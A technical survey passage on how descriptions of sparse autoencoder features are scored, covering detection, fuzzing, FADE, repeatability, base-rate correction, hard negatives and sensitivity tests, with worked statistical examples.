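| Fuzzing | Description and passages with marked tokens | Whether the marks are on the active tokens | Rewards naming the right tokens without their context |
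| Generation | Description only | New text that should activate the feature | Does not penalize a description that leaves out some of the feature's activity |

With Llama 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676. Simulation costs between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on whether the judge can predict all tokens at once. Writing the descriptions costs $20 per 100,000 features, so even detection costs about 30 times as much.

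In the main detection test, Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature, with ten active passages from each tenth of the activation range. This sample can reveal both low recall and low precision. But half of the test passages are active, a much larger share than in ordinary text. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%. If one passage in 10,000 activates the feature in ordinary text, only about 0.2% of the passages the judge accepts there will be active. Inactive passages drawn at random are also easy to reject, so they provide weak evidence about precision.

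For fuzzing, the researchers mark the active tokens in some passages and the same number of randomly chosen inactive tokens in others. The judge identifies which passages are marked correctly. Simulating an SAE latent is also mostly a matter of picking the active tokens, so fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores more strongly than detection scores do. A description that names the right tokens but not their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both. But when EleutherAI first tried fuzzing in July 2024, the judge missed almost all of the wrongly marked passages. When that happens, a fuzzing score can look decent merely because most of the marks are correct.

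Generation is the only one of the four procedures that estimates precision directly, since it measures how often the feature is active on text written to fit the description. EleutherAI asked a model to write ten passages for each of 300 descriptions, and a significant fraction of the descriptions failed to produce text that activated the feature. A description that is too narrow can still get a perfect score. Text written from "stop after don't" would activate the "stop" feature every time, even though the description leaves out "won't". The score also depends on what the model tends to write, because a model given the description "the word stop" may write "don't stop" most of the time. *CoSy* is a test of this kind for vision models.

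Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions on 700 passages. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The raters gave the highest mark when a description accounted for the active tokens. This criterion may favor scoring procedures that work token by token.

### How repeatable the scores are

A score that agrees with human ratings on average can still change a lot when someone repeats the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents in the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying the text corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. For every scoring method they tried, these choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the design of the autoencoder. The autoencoder's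 design accounted for at most 11% of the variance, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus alone accounted for 50%.

They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature keeps its score when it is scored again, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
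|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Explainer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Draw of activating passages | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The researchers call detection the most stable method and advise against relying on fuzzing alone. But scores from every method are far from repeatable when the passages change. The ten features that scored highest by detection or simulation on one draw of passages overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict. Averages over many features varied much less. On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, including one of computer code.

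Fuzzing looks worse on these figures than it does on the human ratings. The two results are compatible, since a noisy score can still correlate with human ratings across a varied set of features. The intraclass correlation also falls when the features in a sample have similar true scores, even if the measurement error is modest. Anyone who wants to select individual features by score should still repeat the test on new passages first.

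### What FADE measures

Puri and colleagues designed FADE because descriptions written to do well on one measure often do badly on others. Its four measures correspond roughly to precision, recall and causal effect, although none is simply precision or recall at a fixed threshold.

| FADE measure | What it compares | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on text written from the description and on random natural text | Precision, on generated text |
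| Responsiveness | Activations on natural text that does and does not express the concept | A mixture of precision and recall |
| Purity | How consistently the most strongly activating natural texts express the concept | Recall, averaged over thresholds |
| Faithfulness | How often the model's output expresses the concept when researchers change the feature's value | Causal effect |

Clarity and responsiveness are both rescaled versions of AUC, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Clarity can therefore be high whenever the written text activates the feature more strongly than random text. For responsiveness and purity, a judge rates natural passages as not expressing, partly expressing or clearly expressing the concept, and the researchers discard the middle group. Purity is the average precision of the feature as a detector of the concept. The feature's precision as a detector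 is the description's recall, so low purity usually means the feature is also strongly active on things the description leaves out.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers multiply the feature's activation by various factors and measure what fraction of the model's continuations express the concept. If 10% do so with the feature set to zero and 25% at the best factor, faithfulness is $(0.25-0.10)/(1-0.10)$, or about 0.17.

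Puri and colleagues applied the measures to descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features. They took 1,000 random features from one layer of each dictionary. Both dictionaries were trained on Gemma 2 2B. They also wrote new descriptions with their own prompts.

| Dictionary size | Source of descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
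| 16,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000 | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65,000 | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

New descriptions raised the first three scores without any change to the dictionaries, so the low scores were partly due to the published descriptions. The size of the gain may be overstated, because the researchers had used FADE to refine their prompts. Clarity was the lowest of the three scores in every row. Many SAE descriptions were too broad, like "belt" for a feature that responds to "under someone's belt".

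The larger dictionary scored lower on all four measures, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had higher detection and fuzzing scores. The studies used different models, but the difference in tests may matter more. Latents in a larger dictionary tend to be more specific, so a slightly broad description reduces precision more. That loss can lower clarity scores but mostly does not affect detection scores when the comparison text is random.

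FADE also found problems with descriptions that score well on simulation. Puri and colleagues examined published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained to achieve high simulation scores. Many of these descriptions had low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

Some evaluations compare a new description with an existing one instead of with the feature's activity. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write descriptions directly from a latent's decoder direction, with no activating text. On a strictly filtered random sample of latents, its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's in up to 56% of cases. The researchers caution that agreement doesn't show a description is correct, because Neuronpedia's are themselves guesses from activating text.

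### Descriptions from experiments

In recent work, AI agents run experiments on a feature before they describe it. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues used such agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested the descriptions by detection, simulation and generation. The results are much better than those Bills and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL in 2023, though the tests differ.

In the detection test, a judge given a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The inactive passages were random text, so this result does not show how many of the descriptions are too broad.

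The simulation test used the standard that Bills and colleagues had found too resource-intensive to use widely. The researchers removed a neuron's contribution to the model and measured how much of the resulting damage the simulated activations could repair. The simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the test weights errors by their effect on the model. The test covers only strong activations, but the researchers argue that weak ones matter little, since removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

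In the generation test, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Such text shows that the description leads to something the neuron responds to very strongly, but not how often other text that fits the description would activate the neuron, or whether the description omits some of the neuron's uses.

Standard descriptions of SAE latents do less well when checked closely. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 latents in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and found that 19 (38%) failed at least one of their criteria.

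| Type of failure | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

One factually wrong description was "short substrings", for a latent that activates on tokens ending in "u". One of the three unclear descriptions used 89 words to describe days of the week and time ranges, and the researchers replaced it with 14 words on temporal information in formal event announcements. If we count only content errors, the failure rate is 16 in 50, or 32%.

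The sample is small, with 50 latents from a single layer. Even if they were chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval around 38% would run from about 26% to 52%. The explainer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. The seven output-related failures would be harder to fix with a better explainer alone, because Delphi shows the explainer only text that activates the latent, not the latent's effect on the output.

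### Errors by the judge

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability experts to write descriptions with the help of experiments. On 27 latents, the experts' descriptions averaged 58% on detection and Delphi's averaged 85%. One example suggests that the gap came from the judge's errors rather than from worse descriptions. Delphi's description of one latent, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. An expert wrote that the same latent is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and this description scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's description also fits the expert's, and "thus far" and "to date" are too rare in random text to cause many false positives. The judge most likely could not apply the more complicated wording.

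Such errors reward explainers for writing simple descriptions instead of accurate ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model. It rarely used the steering tool, which did not improve its score. On one latent, it tried 45 rewordings in a row without investigating further, and gained 2%.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort results when the concept is rare. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference for rating natural passages, and it rated 243,233 as not expressing the concept and 19,716 as clearly expressing it. GPT-4o mini agreed on 93.4% of the passages without the concept, but the remaining 6.6% amounts to about 16,000 passages, nearly as many as clearly expressed the concept. Many of these presumably fall into FADE's middle category, which the researchers discard, but yes-or-no tests have no such category. GPT-4o is also an imperfect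 reference, so agreement with it only approximates accuracy.

Human judges make mistakes too. Oikarinen (2026) notes in *Beyond Top Activations* that even the ImageNet labels used to validate human raters contain errors and ambiguities, and that descriptions in specialized fields may need expert raters.

### Scoring a feature without a description

A feature can have a clear pattern that the explainer failed to put into words. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) therefore removes the description from the test. It calls a latent interpretable if a person who has seen some activating examples can tell other activating examples from inactive ones.

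Their main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five passages, four that activate the latent and one that activates only other latents, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People averaged 64% on 105 latents from a small language model, and 78% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

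Language models can replace human judges on this task if they are capable enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27% accuracy, barely above chance, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.52. Someone who used only the weaker judge might have concluded that most of the latents had no meaning. A faster variant replaces the judge with a small embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, and checks whether the lists for activating passages are close together. After some extra training, the embedding model's scores correlated with human intruder scores at 0.78, about as well as a large language model's did.

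When a latent scores well on intruder detection but its description scores badly on ordinary detection, the activating passages have a recognizable pattern, so the problem is the description or the judge's use of it. Giving the same description to a stronger judge can help separate these causes. If the score rises, the first judge was at least partly responsible. If it stays low, the next thing to try is a new description. When Puri and colleagues changed only the model that writes the descriptions, average clarity was 0.39 with Llama 3.2 1B and 0.61 with GPT-4o.

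A low intruder score is weaker evidence that a latent is uninterpretable. The passages in the test are only 32 tokens long, so the judge may not see the context that activates the latent. The latent may also have a clear effect on the output without any visible pattern in the input, as with the latent in Pythia that promotes "her" and "she".

A latent can have more than one meaning and still get a high intruder score. If a neuron is active on cats and cars, a judge who sees two passages about cats, two about cars and one about tax law could still pick out the one about tax law. The intruder test also can't show whether the latent is active on all the text that shares its pattern, because the test only includes examples of the pattern that already activate the latent.

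## Choosing the negative examples

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 1,000,000 passages of ordinary text. Its description fits 4,000 passages, and the feature is active on 900 of them. The description's recall is 0.90 (900/1,000), its precision is 0.225 (900/4,000), and its F1 is 0.36. The feature is inactive on more than three quarters of the passages that fit the description.

Now suppose a researcher tests the same description by detection, on all 1,000 active passages and 1,000 random inactive ones. In the full text, 3,100 of the 999,000 inactive passages (0.31%) fit the description, so a random sample of 1,000 will contain about three of them.

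| | Full text | Balanced test (average) |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 900 | 900 |
| False negatives | 100 | 100 |
| False positives | 3,100 | 3.1 |
| True negatives | 995,900 | 996.9 |
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.225 | 0.997 |
| F1 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Recall is the same in both columns because it depends only on the active passages. Precision also depends on the number of inactive passages per active passage, which the balanced test cuts from 999 to one.

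### Putting the base rate back

The researcher can correct the precision by using the base rate $\pi$, the share of ordinary passages on which the feature is active. Running the network on a large sample of text gives a good estimate of it, with no need for a judge. If $R$ is the recall and $\varphi$ is the share of inactive passages that fit the description, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,\varphi} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.0031} \approx 0.225$$

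The same correction works with counts. Each active passage in the test stands for one passage in the full text, and each inactive passage stands for 999, so the 3.1 false positives become about 3,100.

Reweighting removes the bias, but the corrected precision now depends on a handful of passages. It would be 0.47 if the random 1,000 included one false positive and 0.13 if they included six. About 4% of such samples would include none, giving a precision of 1. With three false positives in 1,000, the exact 95% binomial interval for $\varphi$ runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, which puts the precision between 0.09 and 0.59. When something never happens in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$, so even a sample of 1,000 with no false positives would allow a rate of 0.3% and a precision as low as 0.23.

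Published tests use far fewer negatives. Paulo and colleagues used 100 inactive passages per feature in their main test, and EleutherAI used 20 in the 2024 version. In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues still drew their negatives at random, using ten per feature. For the description in the worked case, the chance that the test includes at least one false positive is about 27% with 100 negatives, 6% with 20 and 3% with ten. If it includes none, the measured precision with an error-free judge would be perfect, and reweighting couldn't correct it because there would be no false positives to reweight.

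The judge's mistakes also matter more after reweighting. A judge who wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated passages adds about ten false positives to the three real positives, which lowers the corrected precision from 0.225 to about 0.06. This kind of test produces so few positive answers on inactive passages that a person can check them all.

### An interval for precision

It is more efficient to sample the passages that fit the description and count how many activate the feature. If $\hat p$ is the active share of $n$ such passages, the Wilson interval for the true precision is

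$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If 45 of 200 fitting passages activate the feature, the estimate is 0.225 and the interval is 0.17 to 0.29. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down near 0 and 1. If all of 20 passages activate the feature, it has no width at all, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1.

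Both intervals assume that the passages are independent. Passages from the same document tend to resemble each other, so 200 passages from 20 documents provide less information than 200 from separate documents. Resampling whole documents instead of single passages gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

The intervals also assume that the researcher fixed the sample size in advance and tested only one feature. Someone who keeps adding passages until the result looks good, or who tests thousands of features and reports the best, will find high precision by luck. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a procedure for tests that remove a feature and measure the effect on the model. The procedure remains valid no matter when the researcher stops sampling, and it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features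 that pass. Tests of precision on a whole dictionary need similar protection.

Fitting passages are rare, which makes them hard to sample. Only 0.4% of the passages in the worked case fit, so the judge would have to read about 50,000 random ones to find 200.

### Importance sampling

A simple filter can make the estimate more precise without adding judgments. Suppose a keyword search picks out 10,000 of the inactive passages, including all 3,100 that fit the description. The judge reads a random 1,000 of these and finds 310 that fit. Each represents ten passages in the filtered set, so the estimate is again 3,100 false positives, but the 95% interval for precision is now 0.21 to 0.24. Without the filter, the same number of judgments on inactive passages gave an interval of 0.09 to 0.59.

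A real filter will miss some fitting passages, so the judge should also read a sample of what the filter rejected. The general method is importance sampling. The researcher draws informative inputs more often than others, then multiplies each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the input's probability under ordinary sampling and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new scheme. An image drawn at 50 times the usual rate counts for one fiftieth as much.

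In work presented at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, Oikarinen applied this to human ratings of vision neurons. The target was the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the described concept, which is the average over all images of the product of the two, once both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The best scheme draws images in proportion to the size of this product, but nobody knows the labels before the raters supply them. A cheap image-text model called SigLIP therefore guesses them:

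$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\,p(x_i)$$

The first part favors images with a large predicted product. The second part is ordinary random sampling, which gives every image some chance of selection even if SigLIP is wrong about it. It also caps each image's weight at five, so one surprising image can't dominate the estimate.

This scheme reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about 13 times fewer inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that sampling by the neuron's activation alone still improves considerably on random sampling when no model is available to predict the labels.

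Raters make mistakes, and for a rare concept most "yes" answers can be wrong. Oikarinen estimated that crowd workers err on about 23% of ratings and used Bayes' rule to combine them. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images and raters err independently at this rate. If two of three raters say yes, a majority vote records the concept as present, but the probability that it is present is only 15%. If all three say yes, the probability is 66%. Using these probabilities instead of votes reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of a study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160.

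Without human raters, SigLIP's labels had an error only about 15% higher than the human study's, so using them for a first pass over many descriptions is reasonable. However, one version of the human method also uses SigLIP's predictions as its starting probabilities, so its results are not fully independent of SigLIP. The same approach should work for text, with a small language model making the predictions, though the savings would depend on how well that model recognizes the concept.

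### Weak activations

The active passages also need a sampling plan. Paulo and colleagues, for example, draw equally from ten groups of passages, ranging from the weakest activations to the strongest.

The recall estimate depends on how the researcher groups the active passages. If each group contains a tenth of the passages, the average recall across groups estimates the overall recall. If each group instead covers a tenth of the range from zero to the maximum activation, the lowest groups usually contain most of the passages, so the average must be weighted by the number of passages in each group. Suppose 800 of a feature's active passages fall in the weaker half of the range, where recall is 0.5, and 200 fall in the stronger half, where recall is 1. Equal samples from the two halves give a recall of 0.75, but the overall recall is 0.60.

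Descriptions written from the strongest examples often fail on weaker ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) studied 540 latents in the small model Llama 3.2 1B, each active mainly on one of 15 languages. GPT-4.1 described each latent from its 40 strongest examples. The test used 50 passages on which the latent was active, drawn from across the activation range, and 50 on which it was inactive. Precision averaged 0.85 and recall only 0.64, which the researchers attribute to the difference between the examples used to write the descriptions and those used to test them.

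The precision figure comes from a balanced test, so it would be lower on ordinary text. The two averages imply that the judge accepted roughly 11% of the inactive passages. If a latent were active on one passage in 15, the same acceptance rates would give a precision of about 0.29.

The strongest examples can be misleading for two of these latents. One is specific to Japanese by its overall rate of activity, yet it is strongly active on Bulgarian morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words). Another is specific to Turkish but also responds to verb endings common in Romance languages. Andrylie and colleagues note that descriptions of such latents may lean toward the other languages if those languages activate the latents most strongly.

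It is less clear how much weak activations matter. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of a neuron's activations accounts for a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that inputs with lower activations are often very different from those in the highest range. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* likewise reports that labels based on extreme activations are a good approximation for many purposes but miss information at other levels. Tigges and colleagues saw little damage after removing the weakest 92.2% of a language model's neuron activations, but this is compatible with both findings, because the remaining 7.8% is a much larger set than the few dozen examples an explainer usually sees. A good compromise is to report recall separately for strong and weak activations,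 so that readers can decide how much the weak ones matter for their purpose.

Even with samples from the whole range, yes-or-no answers can't show whether a description gets the strength of activation right. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 80 synthetic features. Each has two descriptions that agree on which scenes activate the feature, but one swaps the scenes that activate it strongly with those that activate it moderately. Distinguishing the two descriptions requires questions about strength or comparisons between pairs of active inputs.

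### Hard negatives

A hard negative is an inactive input that nearly fits the description or closely resembles the feature's activating examples. For example, a feature might be active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" but be described as "the word stop". Random text about gardening would be almost no help in testing that description, but a sentence about a bus stop would show that it is too broad.

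In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select inactive sentences that are similar to the activating ones, so that a description has to do more than reject unrelated text. They report that existing methods tend to produce overly broad descriptions, and that testing with similar sentences exposes biases in those methods. They also propose a method that builds a description from several components and revises it repeatedly.

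People can take this kind of test too. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a description and two texts, one that strongly activates the feature and one with a similar meaning that doesn't activate it. They choose the text more likely to activate the feature, without knowing which method produced the description. They chose correctly more often with descriptions from the paper's own method. The test is good for comparing methods, but it doesn't estimate precision in ordinary text, because exactly one text in each pair activates the feature.

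The kind of similarity also matters. For example, the description "belt" is too broad for the feature for "under someone's belt". Sentences similar in meaning to the activating examples might be about experience or past victories, and many would not mention a belt, so the description would correctly exclude them. Sentences about leather belts and seat belts, which resemble the description instead, would expose the error. A careful test would include negatives of both kinds.

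Hard negatives give a lower precision than random negatives do, but the result can still be far from the true value. In the worked case, suppose the hard negatives are drawn from the 10,000 inactive passages in the keyword search. A test with 1,000 of these and 1,000 active passages would find about 310 false positives, for a precision of 900/1,210, or 0.74, while the true precision is 0.225. The researcher can easily correct the figure, because each hard negative is known to stand for ten passages. This correction isn't possible when a person or a language model keeps writing sentences until the description wrongly predicts that the feature is active on one of them. Nobody knows how common such sentences are, so finding one proves that exceptions exist but doesn't measure precision.

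### The search for reasoning features

Poorly chosen negatives can mislead researchers about what a whole class of features represents. Several studies looked for "reasoning features" by comparing text with and without worked reasoning and picking the latents that were much more active on the reasoning. But reasoning text also has its own vocabulary, with many uses of "wait", "but" and "let". Ordinary web text is an easy negative because it lacks both the reasoning and the vocabulary.

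Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they kept the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between a latent's average activations on reasoning text and on web text, divided by the pooled standard deviation.

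They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into web text, for example three single words or one three-word phrase. If a latent represents reasoning, this should have little effect on its activation. But between 45% and 90% of the candidate latents became more active, depending on the combination.

These percentages include effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and are based on the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Both choices raise the total. In the 14 combinations covered by the main results, inserting a few words had a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8) on the activation of 614 of the 1,400 candidate reasoning features, or about 44%. Another 364 candidates showed no appreciable effect.

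Ma and colleagues tested 248 of those 364 with counterexamples written by Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini received the latent's strongest tokens and passages, proposed a pattern that might explain them, and wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased reasoning passages that strongly activated the latent, keeping their logic. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive only if it activated the latent at more than half of its highest value on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative only if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three false positives and three false negatives.

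None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and the model labeled 236 of them as something else with high confidence. Many activated on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or on formal academic phrasing, such as "We are given".

The way sparse autoencoders work may explain part of this. Ma and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which reasoning text always produces the same cue in one direction, plus a varied component spread over many other directions. If the directions are perpendicular and the sparsity penalty is $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and both components have size 1, with the varied one spread over 100 directions. The cue keeps 0.8 of its size. Each coordinate of the varied component is typically only about 0.1, below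 the cutoff of 0.2, and their bound implies that at most about 5% of that component's squared size survives. The autoencoder can therefore keep a cue like the word "wait" and lose most of what varies between one piece of reasoning and another.

The experiments are good evidence that a large difference in average activation does not identify a reasoning feature. They do not show how often someone would be wrong to treat these latents as signs of reasoning in ordinary text, since a determined search might find three exceptions to a description that is right 95% of the time. Running the same search on well-established features, such as the one for Arabic script, would show how many good descriptions also fail this test. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many latents, or that one latent may combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning. Their definition of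 a genuine reasoning feature excludes both possibilities.

### When many features share a description

A description can predict a feature's activity and still fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined labels that people had written for 722 latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents.

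The average of 3.07 latents per label understates the ambiguity, because the most common labels cover so many latents. Judging by the sizes of the 15 largest groups, a latent picked at random shares its label with at least 19 others on average. McCann also measures the ambiguity in bits. Identifying one of 722 latents takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.50 bits, and the label provides 6.65 of them. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents.

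Ordinary detection scoring does not compare a feature with others, so it can't show this directly. Two features that are active on exactly the same test passages and have the same description must get the same score.

McCann's proposed discrimination score uses similar features as a source of hard negatives. For a feature $f$, the researcher first finds the $k$ other features whose active inputs overlap most with its own. For each of these neighbors $g$, the judge compares a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$ with a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge sees only the description of $f$ and gives each text a probability $J$ of activating it:

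$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big)$$

If $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in other scientific text, a judge given the description "plural nouns" can only guess, so the score should be about 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra", the score should be close to 1. However, the formula gives 0 instead of 0.5 when the judge assigns both texts the same probability. Counting ties as one half, as AUC does, fixes this.

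EleutherAI had tried something similar in 2024, taking counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions. That version did not thoroughly account for latents that are active together, so a neighbor's example may also activate the latent being tested and therefore not be a negative. McCann avoids this problem by requiring that $t^-$ leave $f$ inactive.

McCann suggests eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each, or 32 comparisons per feature. Even if all the comparisons were independent, a description no better than guessing would often score between 0.33 and 0.67. The score is therefore more useful for comparing methods over many features than for judging one description. McCann has not yet tried the score with a judge, and the results could depend on how the neighbors are chosen.

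The figure of 82.1% may not apply to other sets of features. The labels come from work by Marks and colleagues on the parts of a model that carry out particular tasks, including subject-verb agreement. Features chosen for that task will include many that respond to plural nouns. A random sample from a dictionary would cover more topics and might have fewer repeated labels. But the 722 latents are a tiny share of the dictionaries they came from, so a label that appears only once in this sample may not be unique in the whole dictionary.

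There is also some doubt about the counts, because McCann describes 470 latents from one model and 277 from the other, with one duplicate, which should leave 746 instead of 722. The "18 layers" the paper reports for "plural nouns" are 18 combinations of layer and model component, such as attention output or MLP. When the same label appears at different places in a model, the features may carry the same information forward, and adding the location to the label would distinguish them. McCann accepts that some repetition of this kind may be harmless, but repetition across locations does not explain every case. There are ten latents labeled "she", nine labeled "he" and nine labeled "promotes plural verb forms", and each of these groups comes from a single place in one model.

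Counting identical labels can undercount or overcount repeats. The labels "promotes plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as different, although they mean nearly the same thing. The count also leaves out the notes that the annotators attached to 70 of the latents, some of which distinguish one "plural nouns" latent from another by mentioning algebra or scientific writing. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to be repeated at least as often, but this is uncertain because the human labels average only three words, and longer descriptions will seldom match word for word even when they mean the same thing.

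For this reason, McCann's proposal to divide a description's detection score by the number of features that share its exact wording is a poor substitute for the discrimination score, though it takes less compute. It would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, but an explainer could restore the full score for one of those features by writing "nouns in the plural".

Shared descriptions and overly broad descriptions are overlapping problems, although McCann treats them separately. If two features both respond to plural nouns but on different inputs, every input that activates only the second is a false positive for the description of the first. Suppose the two features divide all plural nouns equally between them. The description "plural nouns" then has a precision of 0.5 for each, and a test with the right negatives would show this without comparing the features. The exception is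 a pair of features that are active on exactly the same inputs, because no description of those inputs can distinguish them. Such features can differ only in their location in the model or their effect on its output.

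## Features that miss cases their meaning covers

Suppose someone describes a feature as "harmful requests", but it is active on only 70 of 100 harmful requests. The description has a precision of 0.70, which could have two causes. If the 30 missed requests are all about fraud, the description is too broad, and "harmful requests other than fraud" would be correct. If the missed requests are of the same kinds as the other 70, the feature is an unreliable detector, and no sensible rewording would predict which requests it misses.

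Used as an alarm, the feature misses 30% of harmful requests in both cases. But a team that knows it misses fraud can look for another feature that covers fraud, while a team whose alarm has gaps without a pattern has to guess which requests get through. The difference also matters for research. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that a feature active on all harmful requests can help show how a model processes any such request. A feature with many gaps mainly shows how the model handles the particular requests that activate it.

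### Early tests of sensitivity

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested whether their Arabic-script latent was active only on Arabic tokens (specificity) and on all of them (sensitivity), using a likelihood formula to identify Arabic tokens. They put more effort into specificity because they mainly wanted to rule out polysemantic features. To measure both together, they reported a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the formula's yes-or-no answer over 40 million tokens. For a concept this rare, the correlation can't be noticeably higher than the square root of the sensitivity, so the latent must be active on at least about 55% of Arabic tokens (0.74² ≈ 0.55). The true share could be much higher, because variation in activation strength also lowers the correlation.

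Some of the gaps followed a pattern. Besides the prefix "al-", the latent tended to miss the first token of any Arabic character that the model splits into two. Another latent was active on those tokens instead. So the description "Arabic script" was at least partly too broad.

Few concepts have a formula like this. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson instead had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to 160,000 short passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. They tested three features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The features were mostly inactive even in passages where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the concept as highly relevant. For example, the tourist attractions feature was inactive throughout a passage about Angkor Wat.

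Other features, such as one that is active near the word "brain", often covered some of the missed cases. But the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way. Their test also starts from a description, so a low result could reflect a problem with either the description or the feature.

### Feature sensitivity without a description

Tian and colleagues removed the description from the test. For each feature, they followed three steps:

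1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text and collect 15 excerpts that activate the feature. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favors stronger activations. Each excerpt includes the ten tokens before and after the active one.
2. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the model on the new texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share that activate it.

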